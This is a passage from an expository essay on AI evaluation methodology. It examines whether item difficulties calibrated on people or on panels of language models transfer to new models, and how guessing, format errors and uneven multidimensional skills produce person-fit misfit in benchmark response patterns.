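The correlation of 0.05 in chemistry looks much lower, but it comes from only 22 items, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. These results therefore don't establish that human difficulty is useless for predicting difficulty for chatbots in chemistry, although they show large differences on individual items.

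Li, Chen and colleagues also measured two kinds of disagreement between people and models. Their savant rate is the share of items in the hardest third for people that over 90% of the models solved. It was 70% in medicine, 32% in mathematics, and 22% and 26% on the two reading tests. Their brittleness rate is the share of items in the easiest third for people that fewer than half of the models solved. It was 1.3% in mathematics, 0.4% on one reading test, and zero in medicine and on the other reading test.

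A high savant rate can mean that the models solve nearly everything. In medicine, 76% of all items were solved by over 90% of the models. The share was 70% for the hardest third, which implies about 78% for the easier two thirds, so human difficulty made little difference. In mathematics, the corresponding figures are about 32% and 66%, so the problems that people found hard were clearly harder for the models too.

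The low brittleness rates matter more for misfit. A system that solves both easy and hard items has a high score and a regular pattern, and it begins to misfit only when it misses easy ones. On these exams, there were few easy items that most of the models missed. But a weakness that only one or two of the 21 models have would not show up in the brittleness rate, and it could still make those models misfit.

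Leading systems score highly on *Humanity's First Exam*, so they probably now handle most easy questions outside exams too. Su and colleagues' counting questions are an exception, which suggests that the remaining failures are concentrated in particular kinds of question.

Difficulty measured on people can also rank items reasonably well for an AI system while greatly underestimating how many the system gets right. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) created Dutch word puzzles in which the solver must find the one word that fits three clues. In one puzzle, the clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession, and the answer is *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows how three of the models did, grouped by how many people solved each puzzle.

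| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.8% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had failed. On a scale calibrated on people, it would probably score very high without its response pattern looking disordered, because it also solved nearly all the easy puzzles. Some of the 43 hardest puzzles may also be easier than they seem. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle, three people in a row will still fail it about a third of the time.

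Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles and found no single reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's success. They did find some sources of difficulty that models and people share. Puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both, with a correlation between word frequency and success of 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. One would expect this kind of difficulty to carry over, because people and language models both encounter common words more often.

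The match between human and model difficulty can vary widely within one kind of exam. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, studied 18 open models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they compared the probability that a model assigned to the correct option with the share of people who had chosen it. The correlations were highest, at 0.32 to 0.56, on Cambridge reading questions for intermediate learners of English. They were generally weaker on American school tests in reading, history and economics. In a second analysis, based on IRT, there were significant negative correlations on some fourth-grade history items, meaning that the models were more confident of the right answer when the item was harder for people. Larger models did not show a clearly better match.

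Some of this weakness is measurement noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark under 32 configurations that varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. With a single configuration, estimates of how difficult each question was for a given model had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 means no random error. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

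Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If human difficulties are known exactly and the model's difficulty estimates have a reliability of 0.65, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.48. Noise of this size could hide part of the agreement in a study that tests each model once. It could not reduce a strong correlation to the 0.13 that Li, Chen and colleagues found in medicine, and their difficulty estimates should be less noisy because they combine the answers of 21 models. A better explanation is that nearly all the models solved many of the medical items, and items with the same success rate cannot be ranked by difficulty.

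### Estimating the difficulties again

If using item difficulties estimated from people causes the misfit, replacing them should remove it. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* provides a small test of this. Song and Hong asked a language model to answer a questionnaire about computer and mobile-device skills in the role of 1,300 different Koreans. They scored the answers using item difficulties estimated from 6,245 real adults. Two of the 14 items, both about scanning for malware, had infit values of 1.46 and 1.78, above the researchers' limit of 1.30.

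Song and Hong then re-estimated the difficulties from the language model's own answers. Relative to the other items, malware scanning was 1.8 units harder for the language model than for people, and the infit of the two items fell to 0.73 and 1.08. People had also rated malware scanning as the hardest skill on both parts of the questionnaire. A difficulty scale borrowed from people can therefore cause misfit if the distances between items are wrong, even when it identifies the hardest item correctly.

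The test has limits. Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties of all the items, not just those two, and difficulties estimated from a set of answers nearly always fit those answers better than borrowed ones. Testing the new difficulties on a fresh set of answers would have been stricter. The questionnaire also asked what people thought they could do, so no answer was right or wrong. The mismatch with people also went beyond difficulty. On the other 12 items, infit under the human difficulties was between 0.45 and 0.68, so the language model's answers were more predictable than the Rasch model implies.

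### Should AI systems take human tests?

Researchers disagree about scoring AI systems on tests made for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test makers select and calibrate the items on a defined group of people, and Sühr and colleagues argue that a score has its intended meaning only for that group.

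Sühr and colleagues would require evidence of measurement invariance before extending a test to another group. Under invariance, respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. An item with differential item functioning (DIF) violates this condition. They add that invariance may also fail between language models, for example because developers fine-tune them on different data.

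Many of their examples come from personality questionnaires, where an average can hide a different way of answering. These questionnaires often mix statements such as "I am talkative" with reversed ones such as "I am quiet", so a model that always chooses the same option gets a middling score that looks human. The chemistry chatbots' ordinary total scores similarly hid large differences on individual items, though the chatbots were not answering mechanically.

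Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, argue for using human tests to evaluate AI models. They note that many AI benchmarks report a "human" score from a handful of students or crowd workers, which is weak evidence about people in general. A validated school test has well-checked items and results from large random samples. Fang and colleagues gave four AI models that can process images 88 published items from the 2011 round of TIMSS, an international test of eighth-grade mathematics. They scored the answers with the item properties that TIMSS had estimated from students, which allowed them to compare the models with students in 56 countries and regions.

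The choice of scoring method changed one of the main conclusions. GPT-4V, the best of the four models, answered a significantly higher percentage of questions correctly than South Korean students, the best human group. On the IRT scale, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.24). This removes the statistical support for calling GPT-4V superhuman at eighth-grade mathematics, though it does not prove that GPT-4V and the Korean students were equally able.

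However, the IRT comparison depends more on the human calibration than the percentages do. In the models TIMSS uses, unlike the Rasch model, a respondent's score depends on which items they solved, and students' answers determine each item's weight. If those weights are wrong for GPT-4V, its place on the scale is wrong too. Over a third of the items contain visual elements, and reading diagrams was one of the skills on which students and chatbots differed in chemistry.

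Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable to use tests validated only on people for language models, whose cognitive processes may differ. They still prefer such tests to benchmarks that nobody has validated, and would like future tests to be validated on both groups. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Sühr and colleagues object mainly to treating scores as measures of human traits such as intelligence, and accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Neither position is a reason to doubt a plain count, such as the percentage of TIMSS items that GPT-4V solved. The ability estimates, however, depend on calibration with human data. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of the 88 items could show whether that calibration also holds for AI systems, but it would need data from many more than four systems.

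## Does difficulty measured on other models carry over to a new model?

Evaluators who distrust human calibration can estimate item difficulties from AI systems instead. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this with a panel, or reference population, of 102 language models. They fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, then scored new models with the item properties held fixed. They kept close relatives of the new models out of the panel.

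Difficulty can be measured on a panel of models instead of people, but the scale still depends on which models are on the panel. Most language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so they may fail the same items for the same reasons. An item that nearly every model on the panel fails then counts as hard, even if a system with different training would answer it easily.

### Shared blind spots

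A study of word puzzles gives some evidence that models share such weaknesses. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters and asks for as many English words as possible, each containing one particular letter. They ran models from three families in 39 configurations, which differed in model size and in how much the model could write before answering. They also had success rates from 10,000 human players per puzzle.

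For each of seven models, Tuck and Verma correlated how hard the words were for the model with how hard they were for people, and found correlations from 0.28 to 0.42. The average correlation between one model and another was higher, at 0.457, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the comparison with people used single words and the comparison between models used whole puzzles, with 47 words on average. Averaging over many words removes noise that would otherwise lower a correlation. Tuck and Verma acknowledge this and treat the difference as suggestive.

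Tuck and Verma picked out several words because the gap between players and models was so large, so the gap would be smaller for most words. When "data" was a valid answer, 91% of players found it, but the models found it only 6% of the time. They found "ammo", "papa" and "illicit" even less often. Qwen3 models made up 30 of the 39 configurations, so these averages mostly describe one family. But even if every success on "data" came from the other two families, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini would have found it only about 27% of the time. Tuck and Verma suggest that models rarely produce words with unusual letter patterns, though they did not test this explanation.

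On a scale calibrated on these models, "data" would be one of the hardest words. If a new model found "data" and "papa" but missed several words that the panel usually finds, its response pattern could misfit, although a human player might see nothing odd about it.

### Misfit in a panel of 71 models

In their medical study, Luo and colleagues looked for misfit within a panel of models and tried to interpret it. A language model first sorted 7,906 questions from three medical benchmarks by the topics of an American licensing exam. The researchers drew 1,100 of these questions, then removed those that were not consistent with the rest of their topic, which left 645. For the panel, they picked 100 models at random from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and kept the 71 that answered reliably and quickly enough.

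Luo and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of 11 topics, so each language model has 11 ability estimates and 11 l_z values. The l_z values of weak models fell below the −1.96 cutoff more often, but some values from strong models did too.

To check the calibration, Luo and colleagues estimated item properties from 57 of the models. They then estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the items and predicted its answers to the other 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time. This is a direct test at the level of single answers, but the held-out models came from the same random sample as the 57, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of model. Luo and colleagues also don't report a simple baseline, such as predicting that a model will do whatever most of the 57 did on that item, so it is hard to tell how much the ability estimates contributed.

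Besides l_z, Luo and colleagues used a simpler check. They sorted the items into five tiers, from extremely easy to extremely hard, and computed each model's success rate in every tier. They called a model difficulty-sensitive if its rate fell at each step. Mistral 7B Instruct's rate, for example, dropped from 73.1% in the easiest tier to 2.6% in the hardest. The rate for GPT-5, the strongest model, also fell steadily, but it still solved 65.8% of the extremely hard items.

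Luo and colleagues call a model difficulty-insensitive if its success rate fails to fall at some step from one difficulty level to the next. The label applies to Codex-mini, the third-strongest model, which solved 88.5% of the extremely easy items and 98.1% of the easy ones. It also applies to the small programming model described earlier, a version of CodeLlama that ranked last, which did better on medium items than on easy ones. Luo and colleagues attribute such models' errors to the format of the questions, so they advise users to test these models for robustness before relying on them in high-stakes settings.

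### Chance at the easy end, guessing at the hard end

The label "difficulty-insensitive" applies to 35 of the 71 models because a rise of any size qualifies a model for it. For 23 of the 35, the largest rise was under three percentage points, and five are listed with a change of 0.0. Nearly all the reversals occur at the two ends of the difficulty scale.

| Step at which the success rate failed to fall | Models |
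|---|---|
| Extremely easy to easy | 21 |
| Easy to medium | 1 |
| Medium to hard | 0 |
| Hard to extremely hard | 14 |

The total is 36 because one model appears in two rows.

Most of the models in the first row are in the stronger half of the panel. Strong models solve nearly everything in the two easiest tiers, so a few errors can determine which tier has the higher success rate. If each of these tiers held 52 items, Codex-mini would have answered 46 correctly in one and 51 in the other, missing seven in all. If the two tiers were equally hard for it, a split of six to one or more uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine, so several such gaps among 71 models would be unsurprising. The same percentages would be better evidence of a real reversal if the tiers were larger.

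Chance is less likely to explain why 21 models have a reversal at the same step. A few flawed items in the easiest tier could cause it, for example if their wording is ambiguous and strong models tend to choose a defensible answer that the key marks as wrong. In that case, the models would have missed the same items, which the existing data could show. The reversal would then be due to the items and would give no reason to distrust the models.

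Guessing can have a similar effect at the hard end. Once every item is far beyond a model, its success rate levels off near what guessing would achieve, and chance determines which of the two hardest tiers has the higher score. But steady guessing doesn't easily explain the largest rise in the study, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 19.8 points higher on extremely hard items than on hard ones. A pure guesser should score about the same on both.

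Guessing also weakens the study's evidence about l_z, which came from weak models that got three or more very hard items right, where "very hard" meant that fewer than 20% of the panel had solved the item. A model that guesses blindly on 12 such items with four options each gets three right on average, and this 25% success rate is higher than the panel's.

A model with more parameters can allow for guessing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used this four-parameter formula:

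P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing rate c, also used in the three-parameter version, is the lowest chance of success a respondent can have, and d is the highest. With a at 1, c at 0.25 and d at 1, a respondent whose ability is three units below an item's difficulty has a 29% chance of solving it, compared with 5% if c were 0, so a success is no longer surprising. Setting d below 1 also makes occasional misses by strong models less surprising, which is useful for items with unclear wording.

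But the extra parameters need more data. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from only 12 right-or-wrong results per item, one from each of 12 models. When they repeated the estimation with random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. That check used the same 12 models, so it doesn't show whether other models would give similar estimates.

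### When a wrong format looks like ignorance

The CodeLlama version is the only model whose success rate rose between two middle tiers, where neither a floor nor a ceiling effect is an obvious explanation. It solved only 14.8% of the items overall. Ignorance alone would not explain such a low score, because random guessing would get 25% right on four-option questions.

The instructions may have contributed. Luo and colleagues told each model to answer with one letter and nothing else, then used a program to extract the letter. The program also recognised some other forms, such as a sentence naming the correct option, but it returned an error if a reply contained several candidate answers or none. On four-option questions, a model that guessed blindly and gave a usable letter 59% of the time would score about 14.8%. Its success rate could rise from the easy to the medium tier merely because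 the program could extract an answer from more of its replies.

Under this explanation, the CodeLlama version would be failing to put its answer in the required form, which is different from the sensitivity to question format that Luo and colleagues propose. Its pattern would be weak evidence of how it handles medical questions. However, the researchers excluded models with an error rate of 5% or more. If that rate included unreadable replies, format failures could explain only a small part of the low score, and the model must have favored wrong options. Counting the unreadable replies in each tier would show which explanation is better.

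### Predicting models stronger than the panel

Item difficulties measured on even a well-chosen panel may not apply to a new model that is more capable than every model in the panel. The best evidence on this comes from attempts to shorten evaluation, in which an evaluator runs a new model on a few benchmark items and uses the panel's results to predict its score on the whole benchmark. If the panel's item difficulties apply to the new model, the prediction should be close.

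Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, they picked the panel and the new models at random from the same pool. In the other, the panel was the weakest 50% of models and the new models were the strongest 30%. Each new model answered 50 items. The table shows how far the predicted score was from the true one, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

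| Method | New models like the panel | New models stronger than the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items, without a panel | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response model (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response model blended with a weighted average (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The panel clearly helped when the new model was similar to the models in it. When the new model was stronger, the item response models did slightly worse than simply averaging the new model's results on 50 items. The regression, which learns from the panel how to turn results on those 50 items into a full score, failed badly, probably because it was fitted only to low scores, which pulled its predictions down. An item response model, by contrast, can assign an ability higher than any in the panel.

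The simple average improved most with more items. With 200 items, its error for stronger models fell to 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for P-IRT and 11.1 for the regression. So part of the panel-based methods' error comes from the panel, and testing the new model on more items does not quickly remove it.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the simple average. It uses the 50 answers to learn how the new model's results relate to the panel's, predicts the results on the remaining items, and then corrects for its average error on the 50. The correction limits the error a misleading panel can cause, but AIPW beat the simple average by only 0.6 points.

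Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each new model's response pattern resembled the panel's. They took the share of items on which two models had the same result, both right or both wrong, and adjusted it for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each solve 80% of the items would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Nearly all the methods that used a panel tended to make larger errors on models with low similarity, though the link was moderate. For the regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

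This result applies to misfit, because a model that fails the panel's easy items and solves its hard ones will have a low similarity to the panel. Difficulties measured on the panel then predict the model's overall performance less accurately, whether or not anything interfered with its answers. Its ability estimate is less reliable for the same reason.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found the same weakness in newer methods. They used panels of 30 models and a tenth of the items on each of seven benchmarks. Their best method was off by 1.5 points when the new models were like the panel, and by 10.5 points when the panel came from the weakest half of models and the new models from the strongest 30%. Between the same two cases, the error rose from 1.9 to 3.7 points for an item response method (GP-IRT) and from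 2.8 to 3.1 points for a simple average of random items. When the panel came from the weakest 70%, so that its best models reached the level of the new ones, the best method was still off by 7.6 points.

Part of the problem is that a panel of weak models gives little information about hard items. If no model in the panel solves an item, the data cannot show whether it is slightly or far beyond them. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, therefore exclude such items when fitting their statistical model and predict that any new model will fail them too. A stronger model may solve a third of these items, but an evaluator could not predict which ones from the panel's results.

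A scale can also have too few hard items to test the best models. On the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1 and no allowance for guessing or flawed items, a model with an ability of 3.0 has an 88% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 1.0, and a higher chance of solving easier items. The few items it misses then largely determine whether its response pattern misfits.

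### New families and specialists

Panel-based calibration does better when the new model merely comes from a different developer. Bowyer and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the panel, such as Meta's Llama or IBM's Granite, and predicted its members' scores. Their best method was still off by 1.5 points, while GP-IRT's error rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.1 points. A model's strength relative to the panel therefore seems to matter much more than who made it.

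However, the families may not have differed much. Bowyer and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and Krumdick and colleagues observe that most models on it derive from a small set of base models. A panel that leaves out one family could still contain systems trained in much the same way as that family. The test therefore provides less evidence about a system with a new design or unusual training data.

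Krumdick and colleagues built a more varied collection, with 65 models from 26 organisations and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They repeatedly put 55 models in the panel and predicted the results of the other ten. Given a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, their method predicted its accuracy on tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error of under seven percentage points. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the models' results, which helps explain why so few items were enough.

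Their panel left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a preliminary check, they applied the method to one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight tasks to estimate its abilities and eight others to test the predictions. Letting the model reason did not make the predictions noticeably worse. This is encouraging because reasoning changes how a model reaches its answers, but the check covered only one model and 16 tasks.

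These error figures are all for total or average scores. A predicted total can be accurate even if many single-item predictions are wrong, because unexpected successes and failures cancel out, as they did for the chatbots in chemistry. A person-fit statistic depends on responses to individual items, so a panel could predict a new model's score well and still make its response pattern look improbable.

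The hardest model to predict in Krumdick and colleagues' study was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The panel would have included its larger sibling, Qwen2-Math-72B, in most of the random splits, so a lack of related models does not explain the difficulty. A model with one strong subject is hard to place on a scale that measures a single ability. When the researchers allowed for several abilities, the error for Qwen2-Math-7B after 16 items fell considerably. For Microsoft's phi-4, however, the version with one ability was still much more accurate after 128 items.

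## Can a system with several uneven skills misfit when nothing is wrong?

Uneven skills like Qwen2-Math-7B's can also make a response pattern misfit, even when nothing interfered with the answers. *A Short Note on Aberrant Responses Bias in Item Response Theory* repeats Meijer's list of seven causes of odd patterns in people, which includes "deficiency of sub-abilities" as well as cheating and guessing. Honest answers to a health survey can misfit too. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* mentions patients whose answers vary across domains because they have severe problems in one aspect of their health.

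### One formula, several abilities

A test is multidimensional if it depends on two or more abilities that need not rise and fall together. For two abilities, the usual formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the respondent's two abilities. The loadings a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each, and d is higher for harder items. If a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0, only the first ability matters, and the formula becomes the Rasch model with d as the difficulty. Each additional ability adds a term to the sum.

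Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. That is doubtful for some items. For example, if respondents have to read an equation off a diagram and then solve it, being excellent at algebra won't help them much if they misread the diagram.

A test of two abilities can look like a test of one. Suppose everyone in the reference population is as good at diagrams as at algebra, so that θ₁ and θ₂ both equal θ. The sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ is then (a₁ + a₂)θ, which gives a two-parameter model with a single ability. No amount of data from this population could reveal the second ability. Skills that are strongly but not perfectly correlated are nearly as hard to tell apart. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9, a single dimension captures 95% of their variation.

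The calibration then works well for respondents like those in the population, but it can fail for a new respondent whose skill levels differ widely. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, warn that ability estimates become biased when a model fits one ability to items that depend on several. They also point out that Zhou and colleagues, who fitted the four-parameter model to 11 benchmarks, never tested whether each benchmark measured a single ability.

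### Ten diagrams and ten algebra problems

Suppose a test has ten easy diagram-reading items (difficulty −1) and ten hard algebra items (difficulty +1). The test makers calibrated it on people whose two skills rise together, and the Rasch model fits those people well. An AI system with a diagram ability of −2 and an algebra ability of +2 then takes the test.

The system's diagram skill is one unit below the difficulty of the easy diagram items, and its algebra skill is one unit above the difficulty of the hard algebra items. It should therefore get 27% of the easy items and 73% of the hard ones right, for an expected score of ten. In the Rasch model, a score of ten on this test gives an ability of 0, and a respondent with that ability should get 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones right.

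| | Easy diagram items | Hard algebra items | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's real chance of success | 27% | 73% | 10 |
| The single-ability prediction at θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 10 |

Under the single-ability model, an answer that goes the expected way has a probability of 0.73 and adds −0.31 to the log-likelihood. An answer that goes the other way adds −1.31. A respondent with a true ability of 0 would give about 5.4 unexpected answers out of 20, for an average log-likelihood of −11.64 and a standard deviation of 1.98. The system gives about 14.6 unexpected answers, which brings its average down to −20.89. Its expected l_z is therefore:

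l_z = (−20.89 + 11.64) / 1.98 ≈ −4.7

With the ability estimate held at 0, about 99% of attempts by such systems would fall below the −1.96 cutoff. The attempts would average about 53 Guttman errors, compared with about 7 for an ordinary respondent of the same estimated ability. All of this misfit comes from using a single ability to describe a system that has two.

A gap of four units is extreme, so the next table shows smaller gaps, with the two abilities still centred on 0. It also shows a test four times as long with the same mix of items.

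| Algebra ability minus diagram ability | Expected l_z, 20 items | Expected l_z, 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| 4 | −4.7 | −9.3 |

A one-unit gap would usually go undetected on the short test but would put the average system past the cutoff on the long one. Since AI benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of items, even modestly uneven skills could get a system flagged.

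The direction of the unevenness also matters. If the system were strong on diagrams and weak on algebra, with abilities of +2 and −2, its expected l_z would be about +2.2, and its pattern would look too regular. If the diagram and algebra items were all equally difficult, the unevenness would not affect l_z, because the log-likelihood would depend only on the total score. A normal l_z is therefore poor evidence that a system's skills are even.

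### How many abilities do AI benchmarks measure?

Researchers usually study this question with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Several recent studies have found one very strong factor.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than factors found in random data of the same size, kept only one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the three explained together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained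 75% of the total variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not independent.

The strong factor may arise partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in this factor. After he adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough to include no fall. A leaderboard that mixes old and new models may therefore make skills look more tightly linked than they are among models of the same age.

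Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain some information that a single index misses, even though they do not form clearly separate factors. Zhu predicted each model's scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from its scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

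The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites a 2023 study that found three factors in 29 models and a 2026 study that found eight in 60 models. The two studies used different tests and different rules for keeping a factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), the results also depended on the assumed curve relating ability to scores. Kearns kept five factors for 19 groups of reasoning tasks. When he assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability, the first factor accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. With an S-shaped curve, like those in IRT, two factors were large, at 41% and 37%.

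Kearns attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to a new model that accounts for each AI system's size. But the factor split in almost the same way when he used the S-shaped curve without size, so the curve is the more likely explanation. Such a curve does not always have this effect, since a similar transformation of Zhu's data raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

For person fit, studies of single items are more relevant than studies of benchmark totals. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general ability θ₀ and one ability θₖ specific to its benchmark:

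P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − d)))

They tested the structures on withheld answers using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The single-ability model reached 0.90 and the bifactor model 0.95. A model with six unrelated benchmark abilities also reached 0.95, but it was the worst at reproducing the correlations between items. The general factor is therefore real, but it leaves out something that helps predict individual answers.

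One unusual system would hardly change any of these figures. In the earlier population where diagram and algebra ability correlate at 0.9, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 0.45. A system with a gap of four units would be almost nine standard deviations from the average gap. The factor analysis would give an evaluator no reason to expect such a system, and its misfit could be the first sign that it belongs to a different population.

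### Uneven profiles in practice

In Luo and colleagues' medical study, GPT-5 was the strongest model overall and led in 8 of the 11 topics. Its ability was 2.96 in behavioural and neurological science but only 1.05 in communication and interpersonal skills. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 2.04 in communication and interpersonal skills, though its ability in respiratory and renal medicine was only 0.58. Luo and colleagues describe Kimi K2 as 12th overall, but their tables put it 10th or 11th.

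The difference in communication is large but uncertain. Only 31 communication items passed screening, and Luo and colleagues advise caution with that topic. If those items had a discrimination of about 1, the standard error of the difference between two models would be at least 0.5, so a difference of 0.99 would be just under two standard errors at most. The researchers also picked this case out of many possible comparisons because it was large. The finding that profiles are uneven is better supported than the exact size of Kimi K2's lead.

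Luo and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each topic, so unevenness between topics could not have caused the misfit they reported. It could have if they had put all the questions on one scale. Kimi K2's two abilities are about 1.5 units apart. On the 20-item test above, a gap of that size would give an expected l_z of about −1.7 if the hard items came from the system's stronger subject.

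Different laboratories also seem to produce different profiles. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten laboratories on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores correlated at 0.72, so coding scores accounted for about half of the variation in science scores. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 percentage points higher on science than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower.

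Each of these averages comes from a few models, and models from the same laboratory differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the prediction, while Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3 points above it. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing time to answer moved it 7.8 points towards science. A skill profile can therefore depend more on the model and its settings than on which laboratory made it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its method gives each model a single capability number, which predicts benchmark scores well but, as the paper acknowledges, does not show specialisation. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Burnham that found a second dimension in nearly the same data. Models high on this dimension were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. This combination was so common in Claude models that the dimension became known as "Claudiness".

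### Refitting with more abilities

If a response pattern misfits because the model assumes a single ability, an analyst can estimate several abilities and check the fit again. *Appropriateness Measurement for Some Multidimensional Test Batteries* (Drasgow, Levine and McLaughlin, 1991) extends person-fit statistics to tests whose subtests each measure one ability. In simulations, the extended statistics detected a very high share of the patterns with falsely high or low scores, about the same as on a single-ability test of similar length. With real data, they did slightly worse on falsely low scores.

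Schmitt, Cortina and Whitney (1993), in *Appropriateness fit and criterion-related validity*, offer modest support. They studied how well test scores predict an outside measure. A person-fit statistic for single tests made little difference to the predictions, but one that combined several tests was more promising.

In the diagram and algebra example, separate estimates recover the abilities of −2 and +2 on average. The expected log-likelihood rises from −20.89 to −11.64, exactly what the two-ability model predicts, so the expected l_z goes from −4.7 to 0. The separate estimates are less precise, however, because each uses ten items instead of 20, which raises the standard error from about 0.5 to 0.7.

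The example is easy because the analyst knows which items belong to which skill. When this is unknown, the loadings must be estimated from the data, and there are often too few AI models to do so. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibration on a large human sample. Adding items does not solve this, because each new item has its own unknown properties to estimate. Luo and colleagues tried to fit one multidimensional model to 71 systems and 1,100 items, but the estimates were unstable, which is partly why they analysed each topic separately.

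In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju, a student at Stanford, tested a much smaller panel of seven language models on 11,000 poker decisions. When the abilities were inferred from the answers instead of being set in advance, a statistical model with one ability predicted withheld answers best, and each extra ability made the predictions worse. But even the single-ability model had an average log-likelihood of −0.88 per answer, which is worse than the −0.69 from giving every answer a 50% chance, so this result is weak evidence that poker is one skill.

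Sattiraju then grouped the items in advance, for example by whether the right move was to fold, check, call or bet. With a separate ability for each of these four moves, the score improved to −0.60, and the best grouping reached −0.55. Grouping items by content beforehand therefore seems a better way to find skills in a small panel than an unrestricted statistical search.

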